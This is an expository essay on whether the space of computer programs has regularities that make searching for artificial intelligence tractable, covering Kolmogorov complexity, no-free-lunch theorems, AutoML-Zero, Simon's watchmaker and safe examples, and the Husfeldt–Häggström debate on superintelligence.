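# Does the space of possible programs have regularities that make the search for artificial intelligence tractable?

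## Programs, search and regularity

A computer program is a text that the computer stores as a string of bits, zeros and ones. Program space is the set of all programs that anyone could write in a given language, usually up to some length. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so ten bits allow 1,024 strings and 300 bits allow more strings than the observable universe has atoms. The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt has pictured the space as a library. It contains every chess engine and word processor yet written, and if a computer can be intelligent at all, it also contains the programs that would make a computer intelligent.

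Trying every possible program is not a feasible way to find an intelligent one. Turing (1950) proposed testing a machine by whether it could pass for a human in written conversation, and guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion bits of storage to do well. The number of different strings of that length has about 300 million decimal digits, which is far too many strings to try, and nearly all of them do nothing useful.

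Some writers conclude that a search for intelligent programs is hopeless. Others think the space of possible programs has regularities that let a search, or a designer, skip nearly all of it. A third view is that capable programs are fairly common but nobody can understand them part by part. A regularity here is any fact about program space that lets you learn something about untested programs from those you have tested or already know. If small changes to a working program usually leave it working, that is a regularity. So is programmers' use of the same sorting routine in thousands of different programs.

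### Kolmogorov complexity and the counting argument

Much of the argument relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs a given string in some fixed language. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic information theory*, compares two strings of 64 digits. The first repeats 01 throughout, so "32 repetitions of '01'" describes it completely. The second looks like a record of coin tosses and presumably has no description shorter than itself. A string is called incompressible, or algorithmically random, if it has no description noticeably shorter than itself.

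A string of a million ones has very low complexity. Chaitin (1974) explains in *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity* that the program needs only the number of ones to print and a loop that prints them, and the number one million takes 20 bits. At the other extreme, a program can always store the whole string in a table and print it, so no string has a complexity much above its own length.

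A string's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language used to describe it, but only up to a fixed amount. A description in one language becomes a program in another if you put an interpreter for the first language in front of it. Shen (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses this to prove that switching between general-purpose languages changes the complexity of every string by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of the interpreter. That amount hardly matters for long strings, but for short ones it can be larger than the complexity being measured.

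Now for the counting. Take all 2^n strings of exactly n bits, and ask how many of them have a description at least c bits shorter than themselves. Such a description has at most n − c bits. The number of bit strings of length 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − c is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c) = 2^(n−c+1) − 1.

An n-bit string can shrink by c bits or more only if it has a description of at most n−c bits. There are fewer than 2^(n−c+1) such descriptions, and each produces at most one string, so fewer than 1 in 2^(c−1) of all n-bit strings can shrink that much. That is fewer than 1 in 512 for a saving of at least 10 bits, and fewer than 1 in 524,288 for at least 20 bits. In *Notes on Kolmogorov Complexity*, Trevisan and Williams (2012) count the strings that shrink by *more* than c bits, which halves the bound to 1 in 2^c. In their example, a random 128-bit string has less than a one-in-a-million chance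 of having a complexity below 108.

The bound doesn't depend on the length n or the language, so a saving of 20 bits is as rare among strings of a billion bits as among strings of a hundred. A lecture at the University of Edinburgh (2025) applies this to a file of one megabyte, or eight million bits. Shrinking it by a hundredth of one percent means saving 800 bits, which is possible for only about 2^−800 of such files. For comparison, if two people each picked a proton at random from the observable universe, the probability that they picked the same one would be roughly 2^−272.

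Yet people routinely compress files by far more than a hundredth of one percent. According to the lecture, this is because humans are not interested in random noise. Photographs and documents are very unlike most strings of their length, so a true theorem about most strings can have very little relevance to the strings people care about.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Shen proves this with a version of an old paradox. Suppose a program could compute the complexity of any string. Then a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. That program would be far shorter than a billion bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print. You can therefore show that a string has a pattern by finding a short description of it, but no general method can certify that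 a string has none, so failing to find a pattern is weak evidence that there isn't one.

### What "a random program" means

Arguments about program space often include claims about what "a random program" would do. The phrase means nothing without a probability distribution over the space, which specifies how to draw the program. Almost any claim about a random program is true under some distribution.

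The counting argument uses the uniform distribution over strings of length n, which is equivalent to writing down the results of n coin tosses. How such a string behaves as a program depends heavily on the language. Nearly every long random string is a syntax error in Python, but a language can be designed so that every string runs.

The main alternative gives shorter programs higher probability. Hutter describes a machine that reads coin flips from a tape until it has a complete program, then runs it. A particular 100-bit program has probability 2^−100, which makes it 2^900 times as likely as a particular 1,000-bit program. The probabilities of outputs change too. A uniform draw of a million bits gives a million ones with probability 2^−1,000,000. If some 150-bit program prints a million ones, then drawing *programs* by coin flips gives the same output with probability at least 2^−150, which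 is still tiny but far larger. This is the simplest case of the tendency of random programs to produce simple outputs.

If a programming language ignores everything after the end of a program, the share of n-bit strings that begin with a particular 100-bit program is 2^−100 for any n of at least 100. Useful programs in such a language are scarce, but they do not become scarcer as the strings get longer, even though the number of possible strings doubles with each added bit.

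Neither distribution closely resembles how programs arise in practice. Programmers edit code that already runs, and mutations alter genomes that have already built living organisms.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Almost all programs are random junk" can mean at least three things. It helps to give them names.

*Incompressibility* is the claim that most programs have no description noticeably shorter than themselves. If every program counts equally, this is the theorem derived above, but it implies nothing about what the programs do. If someone pastes a billion coin tosses into a comment in a working spreadsheet program, the text becomes almost entirely incompressible and the spreadsheet works as well as before. The shortest program for any given job is also incompressible. If a much shorter text could generate it, that text plus the instruction "run the result" would be a shorter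 program for the same job. So the fact that most programs are random strings does not show, without further argument, that most programs are useless.

*Rarity* is the claim that useful programs are a tiny fraction of the space. It can be measured, and the result depends on the language, the task and the distribution from which programs are drawn. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched a space of small programs, built from 65 basic operations, most of them high-school mathematics, for programs that learn from examples. It reports that even when the task is trivial, sometimes only about one program in 10^12 learns it well. The system tested up to 10,000 candidates a second on each processor core. At that rate, drawing programs at random on a single core would take about three years to find one that succeeds.

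*Independence* is the claim that knowing one program tells you nothing about any other. For the bare text of typical programs, this also follows from counting. Shen defines the conditional complexity of a string as the length of its shortest description for a reader who already has some other string. Whichever program the reader has, it shortens the description by c bits or more for fewer than 1 string in 2^(c−1), so two programs drawn uniformly at random almost certainly share almost nothing. But the dispute is about useful programs, and the theorem doesn't show that those are independent. Two successive releases of the same web browser, for example, share nearly everything.

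Every search for a program is as bad as trying everything only if the programs' scores, which measure how well they do the job, are independent. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider searches that never test the same candidate twice and learn about candidates only by scoring them. If every way of shuffling the scores among the candidates is equally likely, all such searches perform equally well on average. If n of the N candidates are solutions, each search then needs an average of (N + 1)/(n + 1) tests to find one. With a trillion candidates, that is half a trillion tests if there is one solution and about a billion if there are 999. Conversely, if some shufflings are more likely than others, one search beats another on at least one measure of performance, though the advantage may be small.

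A toy case shows that the other two claims matter little on their own. Suppose a program consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, and only one combination, picked by coin tosses, works. That combination is almost certainly close to incompressible, and at one in 2^100 it is far rarer than anything Real and colleagues measured. If each test returns only "right" or "wrong", the search takes about 6 × 10^29 tests on average. If each test instead returns the number of correct choices, a search can start from any combination, flip each choice in turn, and keep the flips that raise the score. This takes at most 101 tests.

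Many cases fall between these. Suppose the choices work in groups of ten, and the score rises only when all ten in a group are right. Each group has 1,024 settings, so ten groups need at most 10,240 tests. With two groups of fifty, the maximum exceeds 10^15. The solution is equally rare in every case, so in this toy example the number of tests depends almost entirely on the coupling width, which is the largest number of choices that must all change together before the score moves.

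In practice, no score counts how many of a program's instructions are correct. But Real and colleagues found that a search guided by scores, starting from empty programs, discovered working learning programs in the AutoML-Zero space. Useful programs were extremely rare there, instructions did not contribute independently to the score, and random drawing could not make enough progress.

It is harder to say whether this is false in general. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) states the usual position that most possible problems have very little structure that a search can use, but most problems people actually try to solve seem to have some. This is an observation about past problems, and designing an intelligent program might not resemble them.

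### Ways of searching

Exhaustive search tries every candidate in turn without using earlier results, so it requires only that program space contain a solution.

Score-guided search uses no information about a candidate program except how well it performs. Evolution by mutation and selection is an example, as are the AutoML-Zero experiments. In AutoML-Zero, the computer kept a population of programs. It repeatedly picked a few at random, copied the best of them, usually with a random change (such as a new instruction or a different argument), added the copy to the population and removed the oldest member. This method helps only if the variants of a good program are better than average, or at least more likely to lead to better programs. The searcher doesn't need to know why they are. The 2019 paper on the no-free-lunch theorems points out that many people get good results from general-purpose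 search methods without being able to say what structure in their problem the method exploits.

A search can also use what the searcher knew about the structure of the space before the first test. Earlier attempts to automate the design of neural networks relied heavily on such knowledge, using layers designed by human experts as building blocks. Real and colleagues remark that good solutions are so dense in these search spaces that advanced search methods often did only marginally better than random sampling. The experts had done most of the work of finding good solutions before the search began. AutoML-Zero used a simpler piece of knowledge, that many differently written programs compute the same thing. The system ran each new program briefly, recorded its predictions, and skipped the full test if an earlier program had made the same ones, which made the search four times faster.

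A designer who builds by analogy takes parts or principles from something known to work, such as another program or the brain, and uses them in a new design. This method hardly tests any candidates. It can succeed only if whatever makes one intelligent system work also makes others work, and if the designer has identified it correctly.

These ideas are about as old as electronic computers. In *Intelligent machinery*, Turing (1948) described intellectual activity as mainly various kinds of search, and counted biological evolution as a search too. He took the analogy with the human brain as his guiding principle, and suggested that an infant's cortex is an "unorganized machine" that education organizes.

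Two years later Turing turned this into a proposal. He estimated that he wrote about a thousand binary digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write an adult mind by hand, if they discarded nothing. He wanted a faster method, and suggested writing a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would contain rather little mechanism, and then teaching it. He didn't expect anyone to get the child machine right the first time. The experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing himself compared this process to evolution: the machine's structure corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection.

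Turing hoped this process would be faster than evolution. He argued that survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and that an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter is also not restricted to random mutations, and someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. In this report's terms, Turing was proposing a score-guided search that also uses knowledge of structure, within a design based on an analogy with the child.

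He offered this as a hope and said he had no very convincing positive arguments. The speed-up depends on the machine being modular, with parts that an experimenter can change or test largely independently. Otherwise there may be no cause to trace, or no way to repair one fault without creating others. A few pages later, Turing predicted that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but he did not explain how an experimenter in that position would find the cause of a weakness.

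## The view that the search is hopeless

Turing hoped that an intelligent experimenter could find a mind faster than evolution had. Husfeldt (2015), in *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The Monster in the Library of Turing"), doubts that anyone will find one that far exceeds our own. The essay reviews *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a machine much smarter than people at everything could destroy humanity. The mathematician Olle Häggström shares Bostrom's worry, but in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing* (2015) he called Husfeldt almost the only critic of Bostrom who neither attacks a straw man nor commits an obvious fallacy.

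Husfeldt grants Bostrom functionalism, at least for the sake of argument. This is the view that a mind consists in what the brain does, so a good enough simulation of a brain would itself be a mind. Husfeldt also accepts that a superintelligent program exists, in the sense that some text would produce a superintelligence if you ran it, but he doesn't think we will find it.

### Three libraries

The library image comes from a 1941 short story by Jorge Luis Borges. His Library of Babel holds every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page, 80 characters to a line and an alphabet of 25 symbols. That makes 1,312,000 characters per book and 25^1,312,000 books, a number with about 1.8 million digits. One book contains only the letter A. Another contains *Hamlet*, and by Husfeldt's count a million more contain it with exactly one misprint. Nearly all the rest is gibberish, and Borges's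 librarians live in despair because they can't find anything.

Putting the books in alphabetical order wouldn't help them. As Häggström explains, you would need a book's first letter to choose the right building, its second letter to choose the floor, and so on to the last letter, by which time you would have written the book yourself, which you could already do with a word processor.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett adapted the idea to biology in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). His Library of Mendel holds all DNA sequences up to some length, say ten billion letters. DNA has only four letters, but the sequences are so long that this library is far bigger than Borges's. Dennett called the set of sequences that code for viable complex organisms "Vast but Vanishing". There are far more of them than particles in the observable universe, yet they make up a negligible fraction of the library.

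Husfeldt's Library of Turing holds computer programs written in Lisp, an early language of AI research, though any general-purpose language would do. One volume is a short program that prints "Hello, world!" Another contains only the nonsense phrase "Etaoin shrdlu" and won't run. A third is Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which kept up a typed conversation by turning the user's statements into questions. If functionalism is true, some volume answers every question exactly as Einstein would have. Nobody knows what that program looks like, but it might consist mostly of a map of the connections in Einstein's brain. Biologists have had a map like this for a roundworm with 302 neurons since the mid-1980s.

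Husfeldt argues that the library also contains something much smarter than Einstein's brain. Otherwise, Einstein's brain would be about the best problem-solver that logic allows. He thinks it unlikely, and rather smug to suppose, that evolution on one planet reached that limit within a few million generations.

### Thirteen characters

Husfeldt calls it a fallacy to think that because computers are good at dull, repetitive work, one could find the program for artificial intelligence, if it exists, by trying every possible program. Lisp programs use an alphabet of at most 128 characters. A computer that performed a billion operations a second and had been running since the Big Bang, 14 billion years ago, would not yet have looked at every program of 13 characters, and even the program that prints "Hello, world!" has 23.

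There are 128 times as many programs of each length as of the length before. The table generously assumes that the computer can examine a program in a single operation.

| Length in characters | Number of programs | Time at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 × 10^10 | 34 seconds |
| 8 | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2.3 years |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 37,000 years |
| 12 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 610 million years |
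| 13 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 78 billion years |
| 23 | 2.9 × 10^48 | 9 × 10^31 years |

In 14 billion years the computer gets through about 4.4 × 10^26 programs, less than a fifth of those with 13 characters. So Husfeldt's claim is correct. Reaching 23 characters would take more than 10^21 times the age of the universe.

More hardware hardly helps. A million computers would extend the search by slightly less than three characters. Each additional character requires seven doublings of computing power, so if it doubled every two years, the search would reach one character further every 14 years. Husfeldt complains that Bostrom pays almost no attention to such growth rates.

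But the calculation applies only to a search that gets no information from failed tests. Suppose you know everything in the program except the 13 characters of the message. Trying every message would again take 78 billion years, but if each test showed how many characters were correct, as with the 100 yes-or-no choices, you would need at most 1,652 tests.

### Simulating a brain

Bostrom wrote that once researchers can automatically simulate small pieces of brain tissue, simulating a whole brain is a matter of scaling. Husfeldt replied that to him, scaling *is* the problem. Häggström asked why, since the work of simulating a brain should grow roughly in proportion to its size rather than exponentially.

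In the comments under Häggström's post, Husfeldt answered that he had never claimed that simulating a brain takes exponential time, though he didn't claim it was feasible either. He then made a rough estimate, assuming that the work grows with the square of the number of neurons and that a brain has about a billion of them. One step of the simulation then takes 10^18 operations. Simulating one Einstein at 100 steps a second would take 100 billion ordinary computers, and it isn't clear that the simulation would do anything intelligent.

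Another commenter pointed out that each neuron has only about a thousand connections, so there is no need to square anything. Husfeldt agreed, and said he had wanted to show only that a problem can be out of reach without being exponential. A figure in Häggström's thread puts the number of connections in a human brain at 10^14. At one operation per connection, 100 times a second, simulating them would take ten million of Husfeldt's computers, ten thousand times fewer than he estimated. Husfeldt added that nobody knew how to describe what a neuron does, so none of these numbers is very reliable.

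One reader tried to defend the original argument by saying that the hard search is for the brain's wiring diagram, which corresponds to finding the right book in the library. Häggström answered that recording the wiring of an existing brain looks much more like copying than searching. That seems right, because although measuring a brain may be extremely hard, the difficulty doesn't come from the size of program space.

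### Why a cleverer search might not help

Exhaustive search is the worst method, so the sceptic also needs a reason to think that better methods won't get much further. Husfeldt draws his from his own field, the study of algorithms. Many problems that sound easy have turned out to be very hard, and for many of them, nobody has found a better method than trying every possibility, despite more than a generation of serious work.

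A standard example involves 100 switches and a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of the switches it names to be in a stated position. The problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies the whole list. You can check a proposed setting in moments, but there are 2^100 settings. If the conditions can be of any length, no known method is much faster in the worst case than trying them all. Experience with such problems has led computer scientists to make conjectures, the best known of which is P ≠ NP, roughly the claim that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but no efficient method for finding them.

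Husfeldt calls the main lesson of a generation of research on algorithms bleak: "for most computational problems we don't know what to do." He admits that a smartphone may give a very different impression of what computers can do.

The argument is that finding a superintelligent program looks at least as difficult as many problems that nobody has been able to solve, so we should expect to fail at it too. One of Häggström's commenters also put the burden of proof on those who think the search is tractable, because when nobody can quickly see how to find something without a nearly exhaustive search, the problem usually turns out to be hard.

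The view that the search is hopeless is a reasonable starting point, but it falls well short of a proof. Nobody has shown that finding an intelligent program is one of the hard problems, and nobody can until someone defines the problem precisely. Hardness also means only that no efficient method solves *every* instance of a problem, and someone looking for an intelligent program needs to succeed only once.

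### The path that evolution took

Husfeldt accepts that exhaustive search isn't the only way, because evolution has already found one intelligent system, the human brain. It started with very simple brains and refined them by mutation and selection over hundreds of millions of years, in environments that favoured cognition. So a path of gradual improvements runs through the space of possible programs to Einstein's brain. But he objects that we don't know how to recognise this path or follow it efficiently.

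He considers copying the process by evolving intelligence in a simulated world where competition rewards it. He says this wouldn't make the task any smaller, since you would have to simulate the whole environment along with all the brains in it.

He also doubted that AI research was on such a path. He writes that researchers in the 1960s may have thought they were following one when they tried to program reasoning with explicit symbols and rules. If they were, the field had since left it. By 2015 the field was moving towards statistical methods such as machine learning, which don't aim to model how thinking works, and Husfeldt thought these were unlikely to lead to superintelligence. The first commenter on Häggström's post objected that researchers were making the change because the statistical methods worked better.

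Husfeldt's later remarks suggest that his view shifted somewhat. In *Skal vi frygte kunstig intelligens?* ("Should we fear artificial intelligence?"), an interview with Arildsen (2019) for his university, he still considered general AI a long way off. He said that researchers in Turing's day took chess as a good measure of intelligence and thought telling faces apart was trivial, but that telling faces apart was the harder of the two. He also said that the potential for an AI catastrophe existed for the first time in history, even if it was hypothetical, though he was more afraid of governments using AI for total surveillance.

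Four years later he spoke at a conference in Copenhagen about AI and universities. According to lex.dk's *Videnssøgning, uddannelse og forskning* (2023), a white paper on the conference, he said that language models such as GPT could now meet the demands that degree courses make for reflection, analysis and creativity. GPT is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text, a product of the statistical methods he had thought unpromising. A program that writes good student essays is not yet the monster in the library, but his 2015 judgement about machine learning now looks wrong. That judgement was the essay's only claim about which approaches were unlikely to succeed.

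### "Not compressible"

A blunter version of the sceptical view appeared seven years before Husfeldt's essay. In *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines two observers who have watched evolution for billions of years without seeing an intelligent creature, and who now argue about whether the first humans will matter. One thinks brains will design complex machines perhaps a thousand times faster than evolution does. The other can't see how, since it takes millions of tests to find out whether a mutation is any good. The first replies that the search space is "compressible", so brains can use abstraction to learn about parts of it they haven't visited.

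A reader replied that the space of behaviours of Turing machines is "not compressible", although parts of it are. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that can run any program, so this space covers everything that programs can do. He asked which space a self-improving AI would search, and said he would start to worry if someone showed that this space was compressible and full of better versions of the AI.

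"Compressible" here means that the space has regularities, not that the programs in it have short descriptions. So the counting argument doesn't support the reader's claim, and he offered no other proof.

Another participant in the thread under *Surprised by Brains* answered that programmers cope well with the same enormous space by writing in high-level languages, which confine them to a small, convenient part of it. This participant saw no reason to fear that better AI designs lay only outside that part. The first reader replied that this part had been useful for everything except making a mind, and that perhaps minds lay elsewhere, which would explain why nobody had succeeded in making one.

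The suggestion can't be literally true of programming languages, since an interpreter lets any general-purpose language do what any other can. It makes sense only as a claim about habits, that the programs people know how to write and improve don't include minds or anything close to one. The failure of AI research was some evidence for that claim in 2008, but it has become much weaker evidence since machines began to write essays that satisfy examiners.

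### If the sceptics are right

Husfeldt concludes that, if his argument holds, superintelligence deserves about as much attention as an alien invasion. We have explored more of the library of possible programs than our grandparents had, but he thinks it is a mistake to infer that we will soon have mapped all of it. He compares that inference to reasoning that because people have been to the Moon and will soon go to Mars, they must be about to meet extraterrestrials.

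Husfeldt then concedes that he may be wrong, and that he is betting the future of civilisation on the difficulty of a problem he can't even define. He thinks his reasons have a firmer basis than Bostrom's extrapolations, but if Bostrom is right and people ignore him, humanity may soon be dead. Husfeldt compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because of what you stand to lose if he exists and you don't believe. So it may be wise to take the danger seriously even if you think it improbable.

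The strongest form of the view goes further than he does and says that a working program gives no clue to where a better one is. If so, score-guided search is no better than exhaustive search, because variants of a good program are no more promising than any other program. Building by analogy helps little more. A perfect copy of Einstein's brain would give you another Einstein, which you could speed up or duplicate. In the comments, Husfeldt wondered whether one Einstein at ten times the speed would be better than ten Einsteins, which he likened to the Princeton faculty of the 1940s. But you wouldn't learn how to build a better kind of mind from either. An AI that tried to improve itself would be in the same position as its makers, with one working program and no idea where to look for a better one.

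Husfeldt can't consistently hold the view in this form. He accepts that evolution reached Einstein's brain from very simple ones by small steps, and every brain along the way had to work well enough to keep its owner alive.

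## The view that program space has structure a search can use

In his reply to Husfeldt, Häggström argues that the Library of Turing must have structure, because people regularly write useful programs with millions of characters. Without structure, no method would beat exhaustive search, which can't even get through the programs of 13 characters. Programmers must therefore be exploiting the library's structure, whether or not they can say what it is.

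Häggström compares the picture of an unstructured library with an argument against evolution. In his book *No Free Lunch*, William Dembski, a proponent of intelligent design (the view that a designer made living things), tried to prove mathematically that Darwinian evolution is impossible. According to Häggström, the proof works only if the Library of Mendel has no structure, so that a slightly altered copy of a working genome is no more likely to work than a random string of DNA. He says Dembski hides this assumption behind "mathematical smokescreens". The book takes its title from the no-free-lunch theorems, which depend on a similar assumption. Häggström thinks it's as unreasonable to assume a lack of structure among programs as among genomes.

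Häggström calls Husfeldt an honest thinker who never pretends that the library is unstructured, and who admits that some method might beat exhaustive search by enough to find a superintelligence. Husfeldt has a hunch that none will, while Häggström has the opposite hunch. Häggström agrees that P ≠ NP is probably true, but doesn't see why that should be much of an obstacle, since people do plenty of wonderful things without an efficient method for every hard problem. He suggests that someone looking for an intelligent program could imitate natural selection, and could also use their own intelligence to make "clever macro-moves" that skip the small steps evolution would have to take. In 2015 he thought there was a good chance of superintelligence before the end of the century, and perhaps a lot sooner.

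In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges gives a biological example of the structure that Dembski leaves out. The proteins that detect red and green light in people are about 96% alike. Making the green one from scratch by chance would be extremely improbable, but making it from the red one takes only a few changes. Gyges concludes that what matters is whether a path of improvements leads from something that already works, not how large the space is.

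### Where a brain simulation would need a search

Commenters on Häggström's post tested these ideas on the simulation of a brain. Häggström had asked what could cause a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with every added part. One commenter suggested the connections between neurons, because a larger brain has more neurons and each neuron needs more connections. But with only about a thousand connections per neuron, the simulation takes about a thousand times more work, which is inconvenient but not a combinatorial explosion.

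A third reader identified a case where a combinatorial explosion could happen. Suppose a scanner shows which neurons are connected but not how strongly. Finding good strengths is then a search problem, like training a neural network. Even if each of the brain's 10^14 connections could only be strong or weak, there would be 2^(10^14) combinations. No search is needed if the scanner also measures the strengths, and the reader expected that scanners would eventually be good enough to do so.

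Measurement can replace the search only if there is something to measure. Häggström remarked that setting up a brain simulation is more like copying than searching, and another participant objected that nobody has a superintelligence to copy. Anyone who wants more than a human brain has to search for it, and needs the structure of program space to do so.

### The watchmakers

Häggström doesn't say what kind of structure makes a search efficient. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, had already described one kind in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagines two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora puts ten parts together into a stable unit, joins ten of these units into a larger one, and joins ten larger units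 into a watch. This takes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies of ten pieces, but a phone call ruins only the one Hora is working on.

Suppose the phone has a 1% chance of ringing each time either watchmaker adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts without a call, which Simon calculates will happen about 44 times in a million attempts. Hora completes an assembly in nine attempts out of ten. When the phone interrupts them, Tempus loses the work on about 100 parts and Hora loses the work on about five. From these figures, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

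The exact figure is closer to 2,000. If the chance of a call is p, the average number of pieces someone must add before getting n in a row without a call is ((1 − p)^−n − 1)/p. This gives about 2.3 million for Tempus and 10.6 per assembly for Hora, or 1,174 for all 111 assemblies. In his shortcut, Simon counts only five pieces for each of Hora's attempts, although most attempts use all ten.

The factor of two hardly matters, because the gap depends so strongly on the size of the watch. The same formula gives these averages for three sizes:

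| Parts in the watch | Pieces Tempus adds | Pieces Hora adds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 173 | 116 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 million | 1,174 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.4 × 10^45 | 11,746 | 3.8 × 10^41 |

Stable units help a little when a watch has 100 parts. If it has 10,000, Tempus will never finish one, while Hora needs about ten times as long as he does for a watch of 1,000 parts.

In evolution, Simon says, the stable units correspond to simpler forms that can survive on their own. These forms can come together by chance, and the ones that last can become parts of something larger. He warns that the model is crude and that its numbers are not serious estimates for biology, but he thinks it probably understates the advantage of stable units.

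### The safe

Simon's second example concerns problem solving. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so there are 100^10 combinations. A burglar who can test only whole combinations needs 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 attempts each, and open the safe after about 500.

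If a program has k parts and each could take m forms, there are m^k possible programs. Someone who can test each part separately has to try at most km forms. The safe's clicks allow this kind of separate testing, which reduces the maximum number of attempts from 10^20 to 1,000. If the coupling width were five, so that the safe clicked only when five dials were right together, opening it would take about ten billion attempts.

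Simon thought the watchmaker example gave a very conservative estimate of the savings and the safe example might greatly overestimate them. Tempus's parts always arrive in the right order, while the burglar starts with no idea which combinations are more likely. Real problems are presumably somewhere in between. When you try to prove a theorem, for instance, you can often tell that an intermediate result brings you closer, but nothing confirms it the way a click confirms that a dial on the safe is set correctly.

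The parts of real systems still interact. Simon calls a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside each part. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the temperatures start out uneven, a few hours later all the cubicles in a room have nearly the same temperature, although the rooms may still differ. After several days the whole building is at one temperature. To predict a room's temperature, you can therefore ignore the other rooms over a few hours, and you need only one thermometer in each room over several days. If a program is nearly decomposable, a programmer can change one part while knowing only roughly what the others do.

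Simon admits that such systems are "vanishingly few" among all conceivable systems. They are common in nature, which he explains by the time complex systems take to form. A complex system without stable intermediate forms, like one of Tempus's larger watches, is unlikely to be finished, so we shouldn't expect to come across many. This answers the objection that most of program space has no such structure, because a search can succeed in the small part that does, as long as what you want is there.

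### Abstraction and insight

The clicks help even a burglar who has never seen a safe before. Simon's second source of help is previous experience. When a problem resembles one you have already solved, you can try what worked then, or something analogous, and skip much or all of the trial and error.

Yudkowsky makes the ability to use this structure the main advantage of brains over evolution. In *Surprised by Brains*, the observer who believes in brains calls the search space compressible, meaning that brains can look at how well a few designs work, do some complicated processing and leap to a much better design. Someone who understands why a long lever lifts a heavier stone than a short one knows something about every lever, including those nobody has built, while evolution would have to try them.

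A reader asked how the dialogue was more than a surface analogy between the first brains and future AI. Yudkowsky replied that it wasn't: "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." Another reader wrote that the space of gene combinations isn't compressible for evolution, and that whatever compresses a search space for people has to do with how brains work, which nobody understands. The reader gave the example of the chemist August Kekulé, who couldn't work out benzene's structure until he dreamed of a snake biting its own tail and woke with the idea of a ring.

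If that's right, how compressible a space is depends on the searcher as well as the space, because a regularity reduces the number of tests only if the searcher can detect it. The same set of designs may have plenty of structure for a chemist and very little for a process that only mutates and selects.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a 2008 sequel to the dialogue, Yudkowsky defines an insight as knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. He imagines creatures that evolve arithmetic piece by piece. They first evolve the ability to add 5, then a separate ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually these special cases cover nearly every sum that matters to them, so general addition would no longer help them reproduce. A creature would need up to 10,000 separate facts to add any two numbers from 0 to 99 this way. A schoolchild learns 100 sums of single digits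 and a rule for carrying, which work for numbers of any length.

Yudkowsky's main historical example is Newton's calculus, which is useful for gravity but can be separated from it and applied to a huge range of other problems. Evolution occasionally finds something similar. When ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, first evolved, they could make far more kinds of protein than the cell was using, which made many later adaptations easier. The economist Robin Hanson is less impressed by big ideas, and argues in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, that most tools also need thousands of small insights.

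### A small stock of patterns

The AI researcher François Chollet's kaleidoscope hypothesis may explain why knowledge from old problems helps with new ones. In the 2025 edition of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet proposes that a relatively small number of "atoms of meaning" recur everywhere in different combinations, much as a kaleidoscope makes endless patterns from a few glass beads and some mirrors. Someone from the 17th century who saw a jet plane might call it a loud metal bird that doesn't flap its wings. Chollet thinks such analogies work because the world itself repeats its patterns. For example, animals resemble one another because they share ancestors, and electromagnetism is analogous to gravity.

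Chollet describes intelligence as the ability to extract these recurring patterns from experience and recombine them in new situations. He distinguishes two ways to find them. The first takes many examples and involves noticing that things are roughly alike, as when you sort beetles into types. The second can work with only two examples and involves finding parts with exactly the same structure, as when a programmer notices that two functions contain the same steps and moves those steps into a third function.

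He applies the idea directly to program search. Like Husfeldt, he expects exhaustive search to find only very short programs. But he thinks useful programs may lie on something like a smooth surface, so a neural network trained on millions of successful searches could learn which direction to take, much as an experienced engineer has a feeling for how a new program should look. He says the evidence so far points that way, but gives none in that passage.

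The hypothesis would explain a lot if it were true, but it's hard to test because Chollet doesn't say how many atoms there are or how to count them. Almost any two things are alike in some respect, so a sceptic could fairly ask what observation would count against the claim that everything resembles everything else.

### Making the next search cheaper

If this view is right, score-guided search and building by analogy should both work. Variants of a good program would be promising because they keep most of its parts, and a principle taken from one intelligent system would have a fair chance of working in another. Each success would also provide parts and ideas that make the next search easier.

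A toy calculation shows how much reusing routines could shrink the search. If a language has ten instructions and a job needs a program of 30 instructions, there are 10^30 programs of that length. Suppose earlier searches have left a library of 990 routines, and calling three of them in the right order does the job. The searcher then chooses from 1,000 items three times, which gives 10^9 possibilities. But if the library contains nothing useful for this job, the program still needs 30 steps, with 1,000 options at each one. That gives 10^90 possibilities, far more than the searcher would have faced without the library.

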